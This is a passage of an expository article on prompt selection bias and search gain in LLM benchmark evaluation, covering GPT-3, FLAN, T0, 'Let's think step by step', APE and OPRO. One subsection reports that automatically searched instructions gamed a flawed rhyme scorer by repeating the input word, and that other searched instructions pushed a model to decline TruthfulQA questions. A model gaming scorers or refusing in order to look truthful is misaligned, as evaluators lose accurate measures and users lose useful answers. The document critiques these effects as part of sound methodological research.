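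The GPT-3 team tried several phrasings for Word-in-Context, but none worked well, and the few-shot score stayed at 49.4%, no better than guessing. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, they used a fill-in-the-blank format for few-shot prompts and a different format for zero-shot ones. With a single example, the fill-in-the-blank format always did worse than the zero-shot prompt. The paper doesn't report how many wordings or formats they tried, or which questions they tried them on.

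Several benchmarks keep their test answers secret and let researchers test a model only by submitting it or its answers to an official server. GPT-3 was often too large for that, and for SuperGLUE, the suite that includes RTE and CB, the GPT-3 team submitted only the few-shot results of the largest model. The zero-shot SuperGLUE scores come from the development sets. If the team also compared prompt wordings on those sets, the published scores are those of the best prompt in hindsight and mix selection bias with search gain.

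Other researchers assumed that GPT-3's prompts had been tuned in some way. Perez and colleagues classed its results as tuned, and Wei and colleagues described its templates as "optimized for GPT-3". Webson and colleagues tried to check whether this tuning had happened.

### The check on RTE

The public collection of prompts behind T0 contained ten for RTE, and one of them was identical to the prompt in the GPT-3 paper. Webson and colleagues ran all ten through OpenAI's API, the service that lets outsiders send text to its models:

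| Prompt | Accuracy on RTE |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's prompt, as published | 63.5% |
| The same prompt, rerun through the API | 58.8% |
| The other nine prompts, median | 52.96% |

The scores of the nine other prompts had an interquartile range of only 1.28 points. Random guessing on the 277 two-choice questions in RTE's development set would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the median of the nine is within one standard deviation of 50%. From these results, Webson and colleagues inferred that the published score came from the best prompt OpenAI's researchers had found by manually tuning on the validation set.

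The published score is 10.5 points above the median of the nine, but wording can explain only part of this difference. The score fell from 63.5% to 58.8%, or from 176 correct answers to 163, with the wording unchanged. One possible cause is a different model. OpenAI did not disclose which model in the GPT-3 paper corresponded to davinci, the model offered through the API. Webson and colleagues relied on an outside estimate that it was the one with 175 billion parameters. Small differences in spacing or in the scoring of answers could also matter.

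Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had similar trouble reproducing GPT-3's results. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, they reran OpenAI's French-to-English translation prompts on two smaller models from the API. They too had to guess the models' sizes. With one solved example in the prompt, their scores were 7 and 10 points below the published ones on BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100. They suggested that the API had changed or that they did not know all of OpenAI's settings.

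The 4.7-point drop on RTE also shouldn't be attributed simply to selection bias, because the rerun used the same questions, and selection bias disappears on new ones. The same model with the same prompt and scoring would have given the same answers, including the lucky ones. If the API model was slightly different, some of the drop may have come from losing lucky answers, but there is no way to tell how much.

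The remaining 5.8 points are the gap between the rerun prompt and the median of the other nine, all measured on one model. This gap is consistent with the inference about tuning. If OpenAI's prompt had been the same kind of prompt as the others, it would have had only a one in ten chance of scoring highest. But there are two reasons for caution.

First, the gap could be partly noise. Suppose the OpenAI prompt and a typical other prompt led to different answers on 40% of the questions. The difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, so a gap of 5.8 points would not be very unusual.

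Second, a prompt can be better than others even if nobody chose it by comparing scores. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's prompts imitate text that a model is likely to have seen in training. The CB prompt, for example, gives the two statements and ends with "true, false, or neither? answer:". The public contributors wrote instructions that a person would understand, which a model without instruction tuning often fails to follow. When Wei and colleagues asked LaMDA-PT, the model from which they built FLAN, to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Someone who knew GPT-3 well could therefore have written, on the first attempt, a better RTE prompt than the contributors did.

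The inference is still plausible, given what the GPT-3 paper says about Word-in-Context. Wang and colleagues' results on other models also suggest that the benefit of OpenAI's wording was largely real. But nobody can correct the 63.5% for selection bias without knowing how many prompts OpenAI tried. If it tried only one, the bias would be zero. If it tried ten equally good prompts, with a true accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the bias on 277 questions would be about 2.9 points.

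### FLAN's two columns

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets. Up to three of the ten could reverse the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of a judgment on one. They evaluated FLAN on three to ten templates per dataset and described the mean as a proxy for the performance to expect from a typical instruction. They added the second column because researchers sometimes have a development set for engineering prompts by hand, citing the GPT-3 paper as an example.

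The second column is only as good as the separation between the questions used for choosing and those used for scoring. Where a public test set with answers existed, the team used it for the final score. Otherwise they used the official validation set as their test set and took a development set out of the training data:

| Dataset | Questions for choosing the template | Questions for the final score |
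|---|---|---|
| RTE | 200 from the training set | 277, the official validation set |
| CB | 50 from the training set | 56, the official validation set |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 200 from the training set | 3,270, the official validation set |
| ANLI (inference questions written to fool models), each of three rounds | 200 from the validation set | 1,000 to 1,200, the public test set |

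Wei and colleagues chose FLAN's template on held-out examples, so the second column includes the gain from searching over templates but no selection bias. The mean over templates includes neither. Choosing the template took up to 200 labelled examples per dataset, so only the mean is strictly zero-shot. The published RTE scores of GPT-3 and FLAN come from the same 277 questions, but only Wei and colleagues documented that they had chosen the template on different questions.

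The columns below cover some of the datasets that also have a GPT-3 score. Brackets show standard deviations across templates.

| Dataset | GPT-3, one prompt | FLAN, mean over templates | FLAN, best development template |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 63.5 | 78.3 (7.9) | 84.1 |
| CB | 46.4 | 64.1 (14.7) | 83.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 34.6 | 47.7 (1.4) | 46.4 |
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 80.2 (3.1) | 82.9 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 67.3 (2.5) | 71.2 |
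| COPA | 91.0 | 90.6 (2.0) | 91.0 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 80.9 (0.8) | 80.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 56.4 (0.5) | 56.7 |
| ReCoRD | 90.2 | 67.8 (3.0) | 72.5 |

On ANLI round 1 and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the chosen template scored below the average across templates. The second column therefore can't be the best score on the test set, since the best score is never below the average. Choosing a template on held-out data can easily produce this result when the templates are about equally good. At ANLI's accuracy level, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is too large to rank templates that differ by one or two points.

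Choosing a template helped most where the templates differed most. The median gain across the datasets in the comparison with GPT-3 was only 1.3 points, but the gain was 5.8 points on RTE and 10 to 11 points on SNLI and MultiNLI, two other inference benchmarks without GPT-3 scores.

CB had the largest gain, 19.8 points, but it has only 56 test questions, so each answer is worth 1.8 points. CB also affected a test of whether instructions mattered, in which Wei and colleagues trained a version of the model on inputs labelled only with the name of the task and dataset. When they also used these labels at test time, this version averaged 60.2% on five inference datasets, compared with 56.2% for FLAN. They attributed most of the difference to CB, on which the version without instructions scored 83.9%. FLAN's average used its mean over templates for CB, 64.1%. With the best development template,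 FLAN also scored 83.9% on CB, and using that figure raises its average to 60.2%, which removes the difference.

Adding solved examples to the prompt made the choice of template less important. The standard deviation across templates fell from 14.7 to 4.4 points on CB and from 3.1 to 0.8 on BoolQ, but only from 7.9 to 6.9 on RTE.

### Counting FLAN's wins over GPT-3

The FLAN paper's abstract states that zero-shot FLAN surpasses zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Only the results section adds that this count is based on the prompt template that performed best on the development set. Google's 2021 blog post *Introducing FLAN* reports the same count in a sentence that also omits this condition.

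The appendix tables make it possible to repeat the count with the mean. They contain zero-shot GPT-3 scores for 28 datasets, and the count of 20 out of 25 comes out if one leaves out three of them:

- **DROP and SQuADv2**, two reading tests. Wei and colleagues learned by email that GPT-3's "zero-shot" prompts for these had contained solved questions about the same passage, so they marked the scores as not comparable.
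- **SST-2**, a set of film reviews. The GPT-3 paper has no results on sentiment, and the score in the table seems to come from later work by others.

With the template that scored best on the development set, FLAN beats GPT-3 on 20 of the remaining 25 datasets, ties on COPA and loses on HellaSwag, PIQA, ReCoRD and WSC273. WSC273, a set of pronoun puzzles, has no development set, so only the mean across templates is available. With the mean used for every dataset, FLAN wins on 19. The difference is Winogrande, another set of pronoun puzzles, where GPT-3 scores 70.2% and FLAN scores 71.2% with the chosen template but 67.3% on average. Across all 28 datasets, FLAN wins on 21 with the best development templates and 20 with the means.

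The main conclusion therefore hardly depends on the choice of template, and other details matter as much. In the first version of the paper, the team tested FLAN on 11,313 questions from TriviaQA, while GPT-3's score came from a different set of 7,993. When the team retested FLAN on the smaller set, it beat GPT-3, which raised the number of datasets on which it did so to 20. For PIQA, the GPT-3 paper gives a zero-shot score of 81.0% in the text and 80.5% in a table. FLAN's mean across templates is 80.9%, so using the lower figure would also bring the count based on mean scores to 20.

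If OpenAI tuned GPT-3's prompts on labels, the fairer comparison is with a tuned FLAN prompt, though GPT-3's SuperGLUE scores might still include selection bias that FLAN's do not. If it didn't, FLAN's mean across templates is the closer match. FLAN's 19 wins on mean score, against prompts that may have been tuned, are the stronger of the two results and would have made a safer headline.

Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT, the untuned model, with GPT-3's prompts and did no prompt engineering for it. They had little choice, because LaMDA-PT scored near zero with FLAN's instructions on most of the tasks that required writing text. But some of the improvement that they credit to instruction tuning may come from testing LaMDA-PT with prompts written for another model.

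### T0's median and interquartile range

Webson and colleagues cited Perez and colleagues as their reason for not selecting prompts. They also chose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, without using any examples from the held-out tasks. They picked the one with the best validation score on the training tasks.

By this rule, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. If OpenAI's prompts were better than typical ones, this comparison disadvantaged T0, just as comparing GPT-3 with FLAN's mean score disadvantaged FLAN.

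The choice of rule also affects whether T0 ranks above FLAN. Webson and colleagues report that T0 did better than FLAN on RTE. In the later tests by Liao and colleagues described above, T0 averaged 80.9% over nine RTE prompts, which is above FLAN's mean of 78.3% but below the 84.1% FLAN reached with its chosen template.

A median can also badly understate what a model can do if most prompts in the pool share a weakness. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the best of four endings to a story or a set of directions. T0's median there was 33.65%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues had argued that instructions are largely redundant on tasks that consist of finishing a text. Webson and colleagues then removed the instructions, and the median rose to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's score. The same change made no substantial difference on Winogrande. Webson and colleagues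 reported both HellaSwag figures in their discussion. Silently replacing the old figure would have meant selecting prompts after seeing the results.

A paper that doesn't select prompts can still select its results in other ways. The T0 team trained three versions of the model on increasing numbers of datasets and tested them on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual and difficult tasks, using one prompt per task supplied by the benchmark's maintainers. They report that at least one version beat every baseline on 13 of the 14 tasks. This counts the best of the three versions on each task, chosen after seeing the test results. The effect is probably small, because there were only three versions and the ones trained on more datasets usually did better, but a count for a single version would have been cleaner.

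#### Training on more prompts

The interquartile range gave Webson and colleagues a way to test whether training could make a model less sensitive to wording. They trained versions of T0 on the same datasets for the same number of steps and varied only the number of prompts per dataset:

| Change in training prompts per dataset | Median rose on | Spread fell on |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to an average of 5.7 | 8 of 11 test datasets | 7 of 11 |
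| From 5.7 to 8.03, adding prompts that alter the task | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

A prompt that supplies an answer and asks for a plausible question, for example, alters the task. Even a single prompt per dataset improved accuracy considerably over no instruction tuning, but it did not consistently reduce the spread. Seven or eight datasets out of eleven is a modest majority, so the evidence for a smaller spread is only suggestive.

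The median rose on all five held-out datasets when the number of training datasets went from 39 to 49, and again when it went to 55. But the spread fell on only one of the five in the first step and on two in the second. On ANLI, some prompts did badly regardless of training, so the spread grew as the model improved on the others.

A small spread across prompts can also reflect uniformly poor performance, which weakens one conclusion from the RTE check. Webson and colleagues suggested that T0 could be more robust to wording than GPT-3. But GPT-3's scores on the nine prompts that failed had an interquartile range of 1.28 points, which would make it extremely robust by this measure. The range was small because GPT-3 was close to guessing under all nine. The spread is therefore informative only together with the median. T0's advantage on RTE is that most wordings worked at all, although some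 still worked much better than others in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

Wei and colleagues had run a similar experiment with 1, 4 and 10 templates per dataset and found almost no effect. This result surprised them, because they had written ten templates to keep the model from depending on any one wording. But they measured average performance, not the spread. Webson and colleagues thought the variety of their own prompts might explain the difference. One of their prompts, for detecting questions with the same meaning, is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two posts can be merged. The models also differed in size, architecture and original training, so this explanation remains a guess.

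### The case that GPT-3's prompts were too poor

The worry so far has been that OpenAI's prompts were better than a typical user's, which would make GPT-3's zero-shot scores too high. Reynolds and McDonell argued that many of these prompts were so poor that the scores were too low. They tested the idea on French-to-English translation with two new prompts. The "simple colon" prompt consists of the word "French", a colon and the phrase to translate, followed on the next line by "English" and a colon. The "master translator" prompt introduces a French phrase and then states that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates it into English. These are the BLEU scores for the two API models:

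| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt, no examples, as published | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's prompt, no examples, rerun | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Simple colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Master translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's prompt, 10 examples, rerun | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| OpenAI's prompt, 64 examples, as published | 36.4 | 38.3 |

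On the larger model, replacing OpenAI's prompt with the simple colon prompt raised the zero-shot score by 14.6 points, to above the score of OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt brought no further gain. On the smaller model, the colon prompt scored slightly below OpenAI's format with ten examples, but the master translator prompt scored above it. Adding a single example to the colon prompt lowered its score to 18.0 on the smaller model and 27.6 on the larger. The outputs showed that this happened because the model treated the example as the start of a story and continued it.

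Reynolds and McDonell concluded that solved examples often do not teach GPT-3 a task. Ten sentence pairs are far too few to learn French from, so the model must already be able to translate, and the examples mainly indicate which of its abilities to use. A good description can do the same. Calling the translator masterful works, they argue, because GPT-3 continues a text as its possible authors might have, and a bad translation is unlikely to follow a mention of great skill.

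The evidence is narrow because they measured only one task, for reasons of time and money. They state that simple formatting changes also improved most of OpenAI's worst zero-shot prompts, especially for question answering, but they give no scores for these. They don't say how many translation prompts they tried or whether they chose the two on the test sentences, so their own results could include some selection bias. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for a gain of 14.6 points, because the translation test set has 3,003 sentences and both new prompts did much better than OpenAI's on both models. Nearly all of the improvement is probably search gain. The published scores with 64 examples were still higher than any they achieved without examples, but that comparison is uncertain because they had trouble reproducing OpenAI's results.

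This result also suggests that OpenAI tuned its zero-shot translation prompts little or not at all, even if it tuned its prompts for RTE. A team that searched hard for good translation prompts would probably have tried something as simple as two language names and a colon. GPT-3's zero-shot scores are therefore unlikely to be inflated on every dataset, or too low on every dataset.

Part of the disagreement is about what a zero-shot score should measure. Reynolds and McDonell wanted to know what the model is able to do. For that purpose, a bad prompt is a measurement error, and the remedy is to search for a better one. The mean and the median instead measure how well the model does with an ordinary instruction. An untuned model can do well with a well-chosen prompt and badly with an ordinary one, as GPT-3 did on translation.

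Instruction tuning was meant to close this gap, so some of FLAN's lead over GPT-3 reflects better understanding of requests rather than greater skill at the tasks. FLAN's 20 wins include all six of its translation results. From French to English, FLAN averaged 35.5 BLEU and GPT-3 scored 21.2 zero-shot, but one solved example raised GPT-3's score to 33.7. From Romanian to English, one example raised GPT-3's score from 19.9 to 38.6, above FLAN's 36.8.

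## Let's think step by step and the searched prompts that followed

Reynolds and McDonell also proposed an arithmetic prompt, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but never scored it. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested this phrase and 15 others in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, and a similar one, "Let's think step by step", worked best. It raised a model's zero-shot accuracy on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

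The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Google researchers had shown earlier in 2022 that large models solve more of these problems if the solved examples in the prompt spell out the reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima and colleagues did without the examples by calling the model twice:

1. **Reasoning prompt.** A program sends the question followed by "Let's think step by step", as if the answer had already begun. The model continues with its reasoning.
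2. **Answer-extraction prompt.** The program sends back the question and the reasoning, adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and takes the first number in the reply.

In one problem, Adam buys two boxes of chocolates and five boxes of caramels, with four pieces in each box. The model calculated that he had 8 chocolates and 20 caramels, or 28 pieces in all, and the second call returned 28. The 17.7% baseline comes from prompting the model for the number straight away, in a single call.

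### Sixteen phrases on the same 600 questions

Kojima and colleagues compared the phrases on MultiArith itself:

| Phrase | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | encourages reasoning | 78.7% |
| First, | encourages reasoning | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | encourages reasoning | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | encourages reasoning | 72.2% |
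| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | encourages reasoning | 70.8% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | encourages reasoning | 70.3% |
| Let's think | encourages reasoning | 57.5% |
| Before we dive into the answer, | encourages reasoning | 55.7% |
| The answer is after the proof. | encourages reasoning | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7% |
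| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1% |

The main claim holds for all nine phrases that encourage reasoning. Their median score is 70.8%, 53 points above the baseline, and even the lowest score is 28 points above it. The headline figure depends more on the choice of phrase, since 78.7% is about 8 points above the median.

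Very little of those 8 points is luck. The phrases were far from equally good, with scores from 45.7% to 78.7%, and in that case, by Hu and Tang's calculation, luck accounts for less than half a point of the winner's lead and the rest is search gain. Even if all nine phrases had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score on 600 questions would be only about 2.8 points too high, by the formula for selection bias. Luck could still have decided which phrase came first, because "First," was only eight questions behind.

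Kojima and colleagues present the comparison as a check on robustness. They don't say whether they chose "Let's think step by step" before or after seeing these scores. If they chose it before, the 78.7% has no selection bias. Two of the other phrases came from earlier papers, "First," from work on robots and "splitting it into steps" from Reynolds and McDonell. Nobody appears to have tuned either phrase on MultiArith, yet they still reached 77.3% and 72.2%.

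The best defence of the headline result is that Kojima and colleagues used the same phrase on 12 datasets, at a time when researchers wrote most zero-shot prompts for a single task. The phrase raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.2% to 57.6% on a task that asks for the last letters of four names. It also worked on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, where it raised the MultiArith score from 25.5% to 66.1%. If the team compared phrases only on MultiArith, the other 11 datasets serve as a held-out test of the winning phrase. They don't say that they limited the comparison to MultiArith, and they describe no validation set for it.

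### How the baseline depends on the answer-extraction prompt

Only the reasoning phrase stayed the same across the datasets. The answer-extraction prompt varied with the type of answer, so a yes/no task got "The answer (Yes or No) is" and a multiple-choice task got "Among A through E, the answer is". Kojima and colleagues repeated the experiments with a plain "The answer is" and published both sets of scores. Four of the datasets show how much this detail can matter:

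| Dataset | Baseline, specific wording | Baseline, plain wording | Step by step, specific wording | Step by step, plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 22.7% | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up after four people flip it or leave it?) | 12.8% | 53.8% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require several facts) | 12.7% | 54.3% | 54.8% | 52.3% |
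| Date Understanding (multiple-choice questions about dates) | 49.3% | 33.6% | 67.5% | 61.8% |

Guessing on a yes/no task gives about 50%, so a score near 13% can't just reflect poor reasoning. Either many replies contained no readable yes or no, or the model leaned heavily towards the wrong answer. On Coin Flip, thinking step by step adds 79 points with the specific wording and 34 with the plain one. On StrategyQA, it adds 42 points with the specific wording but lowers the score by 2 with the plain one. Kojima and colleagues seem to have recognised this, because they write that their method brings no gain on commonsense tasks, which include StrategyQA.

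Over the 11 datasets with both scores, the average gain from "Let's think step by step" is 23.8 points with the specific wordings and 15.6 with the plain one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the baseline, which scores higher on average with the plain wording, though not on Date Understanding. A neglected baseline prompt can therefore inflate a reported improvement as much as a carefully chosen new prompt can, even unintentionally.

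### Automatic Prompt Engineer

Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically. Later the same year, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) proposed Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. APE gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and has it generate instructions that could have produced those outputs, 50 by default. It then scores each instruction on training examples, keeps the best one and runs it on separate test questions.

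Zhou and colleagues tried this on 24 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or putting a sentence into the passive. The chosen instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on every task, and averaged 0.810 across tasks against 0.749. These scores are free of selection bias because they come from separate test questions. An appendix also lists the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each task. Quoting those scores would bring the bias back, because the instructions were selected by their test results.

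To improve on "Let's think step by step", Zhou and colleagues collected the reasoning that the model had produced with this phrase on the datasets of Kojima and colleagues, and removed every case with a wrong final answer. APE then searched for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made the remaining reasoning as probable as possible. It selected "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...". This prompt raised accuracy on MultiArith from 78.7% to 82.0% and on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%, and it improved performance on 6 of the 12 tasks.

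Zhou and colleagues don't mention holding back any questions in this experiment, so readers can't calculate the gap between selection and test scores. During the search, the team used the labels to discard wrong answers, apparently on the same questions they later used for the final scores. APE ranked phrases by the probability of the reasoning rather than by accuracy, which probably reduced the effect of lucky answers. But the gains are also small. On MultiArith, the model answered 20 more of the 600 questions correctly with the new phrase.

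The improvement did not carry over consistently to other models. In later tests by Google DeepMind, APE's phrase scored 58.8% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, well below the 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". With text-bison, another Google model, APE's phrase scored slightly higher, at 65.6% against 64.4%. Zhou and colleagues had already seen a large drop in performance when they used instructions found for one version of GPT-3 on another.

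They were more careful with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. They used 100 of its 817 questions to choose among 200 candidate instructions and tested on the other 717. They also warned that their results were not comparable with the original benchmark, which is meant for zero-shot tests, and were not "true few-shot learning" as Perez and colleagues define it.

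#### Instructions that exploit the scoring

Held-out questions don't protect against a flaw in the scoring rule. One of the 24 tasks was to write a word that rhymes with a given word. Four of the five instructions that APE selected told the model to repeat the word in capitals or with a capital first letter. Those four scored 99% or 100% on the test questions, because the scoring program counted every word as rhyming with itself. The fifth, which asked for a rhyme, scored 55%.

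By the definitions used so far, this is search gain, since the score stays high on new questions. But it wouldn't benefit any user who wanted a rhyme. When Zhou and colleagues added solved examples with real rhymes to the prompt, the four instructions' scores fell to between 3% and 39%, while the honest instruction's score rose to 61%.

On TruthfulQA, the search found instructions that encouraged the model to decline to answer. With one of them, 95% of the answers counted as true, but only 22% were informative and 17% were both.

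### OPRO and "Take a deep breath"

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used the results of earlier steps to guide the search. In their method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), one language model writes instructions and another uses them to answer questions. At each step, the writing model receives the 20 best instructions so far, sorted by score, and three sample questions. It writes eight new instructions, and a program scores them and updates the list. With the default of 200 steps, the search tests up to 1,600 instructions.

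For GSM8K, the program scored the candidates on 3.5% of the training set, about 260 questions. The final scores come from the official test set of 1,319 questions. The best-known prompt from the search, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% on the test set with PaLM 2-L, 8.4 points more than "Let's think step by step".

That 80.2% still reflects some selection on test data. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested several of the instructions they had found and published the one with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. They don't report how many they tested. If they tested 20 equally good instructions whose errors had a correlation of 0.6, choosing the best would inflate the score by about 1.3 points, leaving most of the 8.4-point gain. The phrase also beat "Let's think step by step" on datasets that weren't used in the search, scoring 95.3% against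 85.7% on MultiArith and 54.3% against 44.9% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions.

The gap between search and test scores on GSM8K was small. In the run that found "Take a deep breath", an earlier instruction, "Let's do the math!", scored 78.2% on the search questions and 76.3% on the test set. The published accuracy for "Take a deep breath" is 80.2% on both, which could be a coincidence or a mistake.

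#### Overfitting on small tasks

The gap was much larger on BIG-bench Hard, where each of 23 tasks has at most 250 questions. OPRO used a fifth of them for the search, usually 50, and the rest for testing. Averaging the published scores for PaLM 2-L over the 23 tasks gives:

| Prompt | Search questions | Test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO's instruction for each task | 81.8% | 73.2% | 8.6 points |
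| Let's think step by step | 61.6% | 58.2% | 3.4 points |
| APE's phrase | 60.9% | 57.2% | 3.7 points |
| No instruction | 54.6% | 54.9% | −0.3 points |

Nobody had used these search questions to choose the last three prompts, so their gaps reflect only the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Comparing these gaps with OPRO's 8.6-point gap suggests that the search inflated the score of the prompt it found by 5 to 9 points. The real improvement was larger than that inflation, at 15.0 points over "Let's think step by step" on the test questions.

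In a task about following swapped objects, the search chose a prompt whose gain on the search questions was almost entirely luck. The prompt said that Claire, Gertrude and Dave have balls of certain colours and are happy with them. It raised accuracy from 14% to 32% on the 50 search questions but lowered it from 23.5% to 16.5% on the test questions, where "Let's think step by step" scored 61.5%.

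Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge overfitting. They report that search accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy, and suggest using more questions or stopping the search earlier. They still used no validation set by default, because if overfitting raises all candidates' scores by a similar amount, the instruction with the highest search score will still be the best one on new questions. To check this, they ran two searches with a validation set as large as the search set, and accuracy on the two sets rose and fell together.

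That argument is a reasonable one for choosing a prompt by its search score, though the swapped-objects task shows that it can fail. It doesn't justify including search questions in a published result. Yang, Wang and colleagues report that OPRO beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 of the 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. These counts match the accuracy over all questions, including the fifth used for the search. On the test questions alone, the counts fall to 17 and 10.

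### Separate validation and test scores in newer optimisers

Newer prompt optimisers often use three sets of labelled questions. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes how this works in *GEPA* (2025), a widely used optimiser. A language model reads the tested model's attempts on a feedback set and rewrites the prompt. The optimiser then scores the rewrites on a validation set and keeps any that do best on at least one question. The rewriting model has no access to the validation questions, so it can't copy their answers into the prompt. A final run on the test set scores the chosen prompt without selection bias.

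*SPLICE* (2026) reports an example from SST-5, a task of sorting film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. The optimiser's best prompt scored 59.9% on the validation set, up from 54.0% for the starting prompt. On the test set, it scored 56.3% and the starting prompt scored 56.2%, so the gain shrank from 5.9 points to 0.1.

Most searches retain more of their gain. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) followed 17 runs that each ended with an edited prompt, and about two thirds of the average validation gain carried over to the test questions. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test and three lost one test question each. In the table, the OPRO rows use PaLM 2-L:

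| Search | Compared with | Gain on the questions used for choosing | Gain on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO on GSM8K, "Let's do the math!" | Let's solve the problem | 17.7 points | 15.5 points |
| OPRO on 23 BIG-bench Hard tasks | Let's think step by step | 20.2 points | 15.0 points |
| OPRO on 23 BIG-bench Hard tasks | no instruction | 27.2 points | 18.3 points |
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 17 runs | starting prompt | 7.9 points | 5.2 points |
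| *SPLICE* on SST-5 | starting prompt | 5.9 points | 0.1 points |

These gains are measured against a fixed starting prompt, which may be unusually poor. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the gain over a typical candidate. It compares the chosen prompt with the average of up to about a dozen leading candidates, using test questions that the search never used. The chosen prompt was ahead by a median of 1.7 points. Once a search has found a group of decent prompts, picking the best of them apparently adds little.

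Trying more candidates helps to find a good prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared runs that accepted every rewrite with runs that used validation questions to decide which to accept. Validation brought a significant improvement when there were five rewrites to choose from at each step, but not when there was only one. In that setting, the benefit came mainly from having more chances at a good prompt, not from rejecting bad ones.

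The size of the validation set matters too. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development questions right, but their scores differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out questions. The development scores gave no basis for choosing between them.

### What a published prompt can and cannot reveal

Automated searches can record every candidate prompt and its score. People who adjust prompts by hand rarely keep such records and usually publish only the final wording. Others can then test that prompt on new questions to measure its true accuracy, but they can't tell from the wording how many alternatives the researcher tried, or on which questions.

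In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Tom Silver (2026) invited readers to guess which of two prompts worked better. Both ask GPT-4.1 to solve planning problems written in a formal language, and both contain the words "step by step". Silver had adjusted one until it solved as many of ten tasks as possible, and the other until it solved few. Prompt 1 tells the model that it is an AI planner, asks it to explain its reasoning at each stage and shows what the finished plan should look like. Prompt 2 asks the model to imagine narrating a story in which an agent acts, and to summarise the actions at the end.

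The storytelling prompt scored 80% and the planner prompt 30%. Many readers would probably guess the opposite, since the planner prompt is more direct and includes a sample of the output. A reviewer who saw either prompt in a paper couldn't tell how much work went into it or how much difference that work made.

The demonstration doesn't show that the storytelling prompt is better. With ten tasks, a single score has a standard deviation of about 16 points. If Silver had tried ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 55% and independent errors, the best would have scored about 79% on average and the worst about 31%. With a correlation of 0.6 between the errors, he would have needed about 100 prompts to produce such a contrast by luck. Silver doesn't report how many he tried.

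Silver has no objection to prompt engineering as such, only to changing the prompt in order to do better on test data. He proposes five rules:

- Optimise prompts on a validation set and not on the test set.
- Report as much as possible about how the optimisation went.
- State what kind of generalisation the paper claims, and how far it extends.
- Take part in benchmarks whose test sets are truly hidden and where adjusting prompts to the test counts as cheating.
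- Take particular care with claims about generalisation in reinforcement learning, where researchers often accept training on the test set.

He admits that the second rule is hard to follow if the honest description is "I varied the words until it worked". Kojima and colleagues' table comes closer to giving readers what they need, because it shows how well the method works with other phrases.

Silver also passes on Nishanth Kumar's suggestion that researchers ask a language model to paraphrase the published prompt, then report the paraphrases' scores next to the original's. If the scores are similar, the result doesn't depend on one lucky wording. A large drop could reflect either selection bias or search gain, and only testing on new questions can separate the two.

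Zahra Bashir, whom Silver also quotes, would go further and choose prompts by their average score over close paraphrases, perhaps with a penalty for large differences. Bashir expects paraphrases of a high-scoring prompt to tend to score well too, but regards this as an open question. One of OPRO's results is discouraging. On the GSM8K test set with PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored 49.4%. On 1,319 questions, these differences are far too large to be luck.

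## Comparing the best prompt with the best of many random guessers

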